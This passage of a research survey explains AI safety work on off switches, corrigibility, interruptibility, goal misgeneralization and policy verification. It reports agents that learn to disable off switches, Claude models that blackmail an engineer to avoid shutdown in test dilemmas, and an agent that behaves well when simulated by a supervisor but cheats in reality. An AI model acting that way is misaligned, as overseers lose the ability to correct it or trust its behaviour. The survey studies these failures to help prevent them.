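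Their measure combines two estimates. Probes on the activations give a belief q, a probability for each possible combination of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. A second model infers how much the agent values each state, g(s), by finding values that make its observed actions likely. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the belief–action gap is

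R = maxₐ′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

where E is the average over states s drawn from q. The gap is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action for its own decoded belief.

For example, suppose the belief gives cell A a probability of 0.6 and cell B a probability of 0.4. Moving right leads to a state worth 1 from A and 0 from B, for an average of 0.6. Moving left leads to a state worth 0 from A and 0.5 from B, for an average of 0.2. If the agent moves left, the gap between its move and the better one is 0.4. An agent that knew its cell could always pick the better move and would expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Perfect information is therefore worth another 0.2, which brings the total loss from moving left to 0.6.

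| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After the model reasoned, its actions matched the decoded beliefs more closely, but those beliefs were less precise. In states not used to train them, the probes identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not improve the model's choices simply by giving it a more precise estimate of its position.

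The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers fitted separate values for the two conditions. The values inferred before reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the actions in new states, hardly better than a random guess among four, while those inferred afterwards predicted 45.2%. Part of the fall in the gap may therefore come from a better estimate of the values. The less precise beliefs don't necessarily mean that the model had lost track of its position, because the probes used only the last three tokens before the action and the full grid was still in the prompt.

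Direct questions to the model also suggest that its actions don't always reflect the information it has. In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered that the direction was blocked but still chose it. The model's favoured action changed 682 times as it reasoned, and only 14 of those changes came with a change in whether its answers about the current state were correct.

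When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice in every case where its eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. The edits targeted the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the decision was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations at these tokens in one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's action in at most 20.8% of cases.

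The model may still use the information at those tokens despite these results. The probe predicted how settled the choice was, while the edits were meant to change which action the model chose, and these may depend on different activations. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, so it could still affect the choice.

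## How does the representation affect safety?

Whether an agent stores a single estimate of its goal or a distribution over possible goals can affect whether it lets people correct its faults. The representation also affects how the agent behaves in unfamiliar situations and what people can prove about it in advance.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is designed to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which gives a utility of 0. Or it can defer to the person by announcing the plan and letting them either allow it or press the switch.

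Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A person who always judges correctly will allow the plan only if it is good, so letting that person decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving its off switch alone.

A robot that stores only one estimate of the plan's value, 2, gains nothing by deferring to a person. It calculates that a person who never makes mistakes would always allow the plan, so deferring is also worth 2. If it expects the person to press the switch by mistake 1% of the time, deferring is worth 1.98, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

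In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward function behaves the same whether it stores a distribution over reward functions or just their average. An off switch changes this because the agent can learn about the reward from a person's decision to press it.

If the person errs with probability p, deferring is worth 6 − 10p, which is better than acting only when p is below 0.4. Since 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong to act, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it would. This standard rises as the robot learns. Once it is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10p, so deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time.

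People may judge better when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who allows a plan of utility U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the person errs 27% of the time when the plan is worth +10 or −10, and deferring is worth 3.3. If the plan is worth only +1 or −1, the person errs 47.5% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.125 and acting 0.2, so the robot bypasses the person.

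Sometimes a person should not be able to switch an agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the toddler's reach.

A designer could make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this would make the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't sufficient. In the first example, a robot facing a person who errs half the time is uncertain and still does better by acting.

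The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn about the person's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Errors in the robot's model of the reward

The argument for deferring assumes that the true values are among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which they may not be. A plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot believes the plan is worth either 2 or 54. It then prefers the plan even if the person tells it to shut down, because both values it considers are higher than that of the alternative. The person therefore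 loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot can earn in the other cases.

The outcome in Carey's example is better if the robot has a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The person can order the safe alternative and shut the robot down if it pursues the plan anyway, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations in which the rule applies. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it works properly. If the reward instead exactly equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, even the smallest benefit from avoiding the shutdown button will make the robot avoid it.

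Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had already studied a milder error, in which the robot's model leaves out features the person cares about. Their robot infers the weights of a reward function from the person's orders and may then disobey an order it judges to be a mistake. Suppose its model describes three actions by the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot may disobey any order to take it, which is dangerous if that action is "shut down".

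In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and sometimes earned less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a model with too many features.

In one proposed test, the robot obeys its first orders (ten in the simulations) and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen only that order. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey from then on. The test uses a robot that stores the single most likely set of weights, because such a robot should follow almost any first order. That robot is also less sensitive to misjudging how rational the person is. The misjudgment multiplies all its estimated weights by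 the same factor, which doesn't change the best action, but it can change the choice of a robot that averages over a posterior. A point estimate can therefore be safer than a posterior in some respects.

Carey objects that the test relies on the same faulty model. If a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, it predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test and then takes the bad action every time. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module, and Carey leaves open how to design such a system.

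### Using a posterior cautiously

Many of the exploring agents described earlier add a bonus to actions with uncertain results. An agent can instead use its posterior to avoid such actions.

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. Suppose a familiar route gives a reward of 0.8, and a shortcut gives 1 under a model with probability 0.9 and 0 under a model with probability 0.1. An agent that averages over the models takes the shortcut, which has an expected reward of 0.9. The pessimistic agent takes the familiar route if its threshold is 0.95, because it keeps both models. If the threshold is 0.85, it keeps only the first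 model and takes the shortcut.

A pessimistic agent explores too little to learn well on its own, so it can hand control to a mentor, such as a person. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of it asking for help falls towards zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough and its models include the true world, then with high probability it never causes an event of a kind that hasn't happened before. The agent is a mathematical idealisation, not a practical algorithm.

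*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a separate system that estimates the probability of harm before an agent acts. Evidence rarely counts heavily against a true theory, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior, however long the system runs. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the posterior stays at or above 0.005 with probability at least 95%. The system can therefore use, as its bound on the probability of harm, the highest value predicted by any theory with a posterior of at least 0.005.

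For example, suppose a theory with probability 0.9 predicts a 0.1% chance that an action will cause harm, and another with probability 0.1 predicts a 20% chance. The average risk is about 2%, but the cautious bound is 20%. A system that blocks any action with more than a 5% risk would block this one only if it used the bound.

The guarantee requires the true theory to be among those the system considers, and the designer doesn't know its prior probability. If the prior could be as low as one in a million, the system has to take into account theories with posteriors down to 0.00000005. There can be up to 20 million of these, and a single one that predicts harm is enough to block an action. The system also needs an accurate posterior, which current neural networks don't provide. In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals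 of its own and could act as this kind of guard.

### Goals that generalise in the wrong way

An agent may also be dangerous because it has learned a goal that produces the intended behavior in training but not in new situations. The standard example is the video game CoinRun, in which an agent has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin. The reward was correct, but in training the agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

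More varied training reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins at random in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) trained only on levels with the coin at the end, then continued learning on levels with the coin elsewhere. It received no rewards on these later levels but still learned to pursue the coin.

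A table that records the coin's position would fail differently from the network in CoinRun. Suppose the corridor has a coin that is always in cell 4 during training, and the table has an entry for each combination of agent position, coin position and action. If a designer then moves the coin to cell 2, the agent is in a state it has never visited, where all entries still have their initial values. If those values are equal, the agent has no preference among actions, so it doesn't competently pursue the wrong goal. But if the table records only the agent's position, the agent goes right wherever the coin is, as the network does.

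The designer of a value table can choose its initial values, which serve as defaults for actions the agent hasn't tried. High initial values, as in Jin and colleagues' algorithm, make the agent try all of these actions, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Low initial values make it prefer actions that have worked before. A network has no such default, because training also changes its outputs for unfamiliar states.

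Networks can also behave incompetently in new situations. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues trained two agents with small networks to cross a bridge over lava, then tested them with the bridge moved by one cell. Agents earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step. They averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. Some ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

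### Which alignment training carries over?

Language models face new situations all the time, so it matters whether training them to behave well in one setting also works in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude models. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, they could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

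The researchers trained copies of this model on different data, with these results:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

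The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the test, even though it contained only conversations in which a person, not the AI, had to make the decision. The model trained on the advice data also did best in a broader automated test for misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the original test improved the score on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Such training also makes the original test less useful for detecting problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

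The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude wrote the advice data by drafting each answer and then revising it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour arose because safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, without tool-use tasks. In an unfamiliar setting, they think, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. This resembles a table falling back on its initial values, except that nobody chose the model's default. In one test that supports this explanation, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude.

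Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well was also meant to change their default behavior. It reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The experiments mainly used two sizes of Claude model and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some methods work better than others, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. They also say their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would do something catastrophic on its own initiative.

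### Making an agent indifferent to interruption

Another approach to the off switch is to design the learning algorithm so that interruptions don't affect what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. Whenever it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it may learn to stay indoors.

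Q-learning avoids this because its target uses the best next action, even if someone forces the agent to take a different one. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action the agent actually takes. Suppose the left exit of the corridor pays 0.95 and the right exit pays 1, and a person forces the agent to step left four times out of five when it is in cell 4. The values in cell 3 converge to the following:

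| Action in cell 3 | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Step left | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Step right | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The Sarsa agent learns to turn left to avoid the place where people interrupt it, while the Q-learning agent keeps going right, as if nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table learns the same optimal policy with or without interruptions, provided it still tries every action in every state infinitely often. People therefore can't interrupt it every time at first, but the probability of interruption can gradually approach 1. Sarsa has the same property if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

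*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the proof to overrides that depend on the agent's whole policy. In one test, an agent could cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. A supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and stopped the agent if it cheated there. Q-learning cheated both in the simulation and in reality, so the supervisor caught it every time. An evolutionary algorithm, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning agent is preferable despite its lower reward because it makes the flaw obvious.

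Ignoring changes to the agent's actions can also be harmful. In another test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later actions would then be random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because Q-learning ignores these random actions, just as it ignores interruptions. The algorithms that avoided the whisky also learned to disable an off switch. To get the right behaviour in both cases, a designer has to decide in advance which changes to the agent's actions it should ignore.

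### Does this indifference survive in a neural network?

Leike and colleagues tested this with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, and A2C, a policy-gradient method. Each agent used a small network and had to pass through a cell with a 50% chance of being stopped there for the rest of the episode. It could prevent the interruption by taking a longer path over a button. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theory for tables predicts.

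Rainbow's result depended on two changes. Leike and colleagues had to turn off targets that include rewards from several steps, because these depend on the actions the agent actually takes. They also had to make the agent learn from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had chosen. Otherwise, it would have learned to associate the result of the interruption with its chosen action.

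The proof doesn't carry over to networks, because it relies on each entry of the table having its own value. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each state, and with shared weights this can change every value. In the corridor with one shared weight, w settles at 1.33 if the agent always steps right. If a person stops the agent in cell 4 in half of the episodes, before it can take the last step, w settles at 2. If this happens in three quarters of the episodes or more, w grows without limit. An agent with a table would learn the last step more slowly but end up with the same values. Rainbow's success shows that an agent with a small network can remain indifferent to interruption, but it doesn't show that this holds for networks in general.

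There is even less reason to expect indifference to interruption in language models, which usually learn by policy gradient. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made indifferent, and A2C, one such method, learned to disable the switch.

### Proving that a policy is safe

Tests can reveal unsafe behaviour but can't rule it out. For a small value table, a program can check the chosen action in every state. For a network, one option is to train a decision tree to imitate it and then check the tree. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance to an obstacle is below two metres.

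The best-known method, VIPER, comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It repeats the following steps and keeps the best tree:

1. It lets the current tree act and records the states it reaches. In the first round, the network acts instead.
2. It labels each state with the action the network would have taken.
3. It trains a new tree on all the data so far, giving more weight to states where a bad action would be costly.

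As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, the weight is the state's value minus the value of its worst action. In the original corridor, the weight is 0.729 in cell 1, where a step left ends the episode with no reward, and 0.19 in cell 4, where a step left only causes a delay. Training the tree therefore puts more emphasis on choosing the right action in cell 1.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied this approach to teams of agents that learn to communicate, such as drones. They translated the decision trees into the input language of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. To keep the calculation manageable, they checked pairs of agents and added up the risks. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so if each pair has at most a 0.01% chance of colliding, the chance of any collision is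 at most 0.45%.

Farooq and Iqbal's trees chose the same action as the original networks 97.9% of the time. If the differences were independent, a tree and its network would agree on 100 decisions in a row only 12% of the time, so a proof about the tree doesn't automatically hold for the network. When they simulated the networks, the resulting probabilities differed from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. That is reassuring if the acceptable risk is 10%, but less so if it is 1%. The proof also depends on a model, estimated from data, of how neighbouring agents behave.

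A designer can avoid the mismatch by using the tree itself to control the agent, but the tree may perform worse than the network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that extracted trees do badly when no tree approximates the network well. A larger tree can be more accurate, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER's trees can become too large for a person to follow, though a program can still check them. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that some of this size is unnecessary, because VIPER doesn't find the best trade-off between size and performance.

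The alternative is to verify the network directly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) describes programs that take a trained network and a safety requirement and return a counterexample, a guarantee about which states the agent can reach, or a list of unsafe regions. One technique, bound propagation, calculates the range of possible outputs for a range of inputs. For instance, if x and y are both between 0 and 1, 2x − y must be between −1 and 2. If the lowest possible score for braking is higher than the highest possible score for accelerating, the network will not choose accelerating over braking for any input in that range. Proving that a vehicle will never crash also requires a model of how it moves and what other traffic can do.
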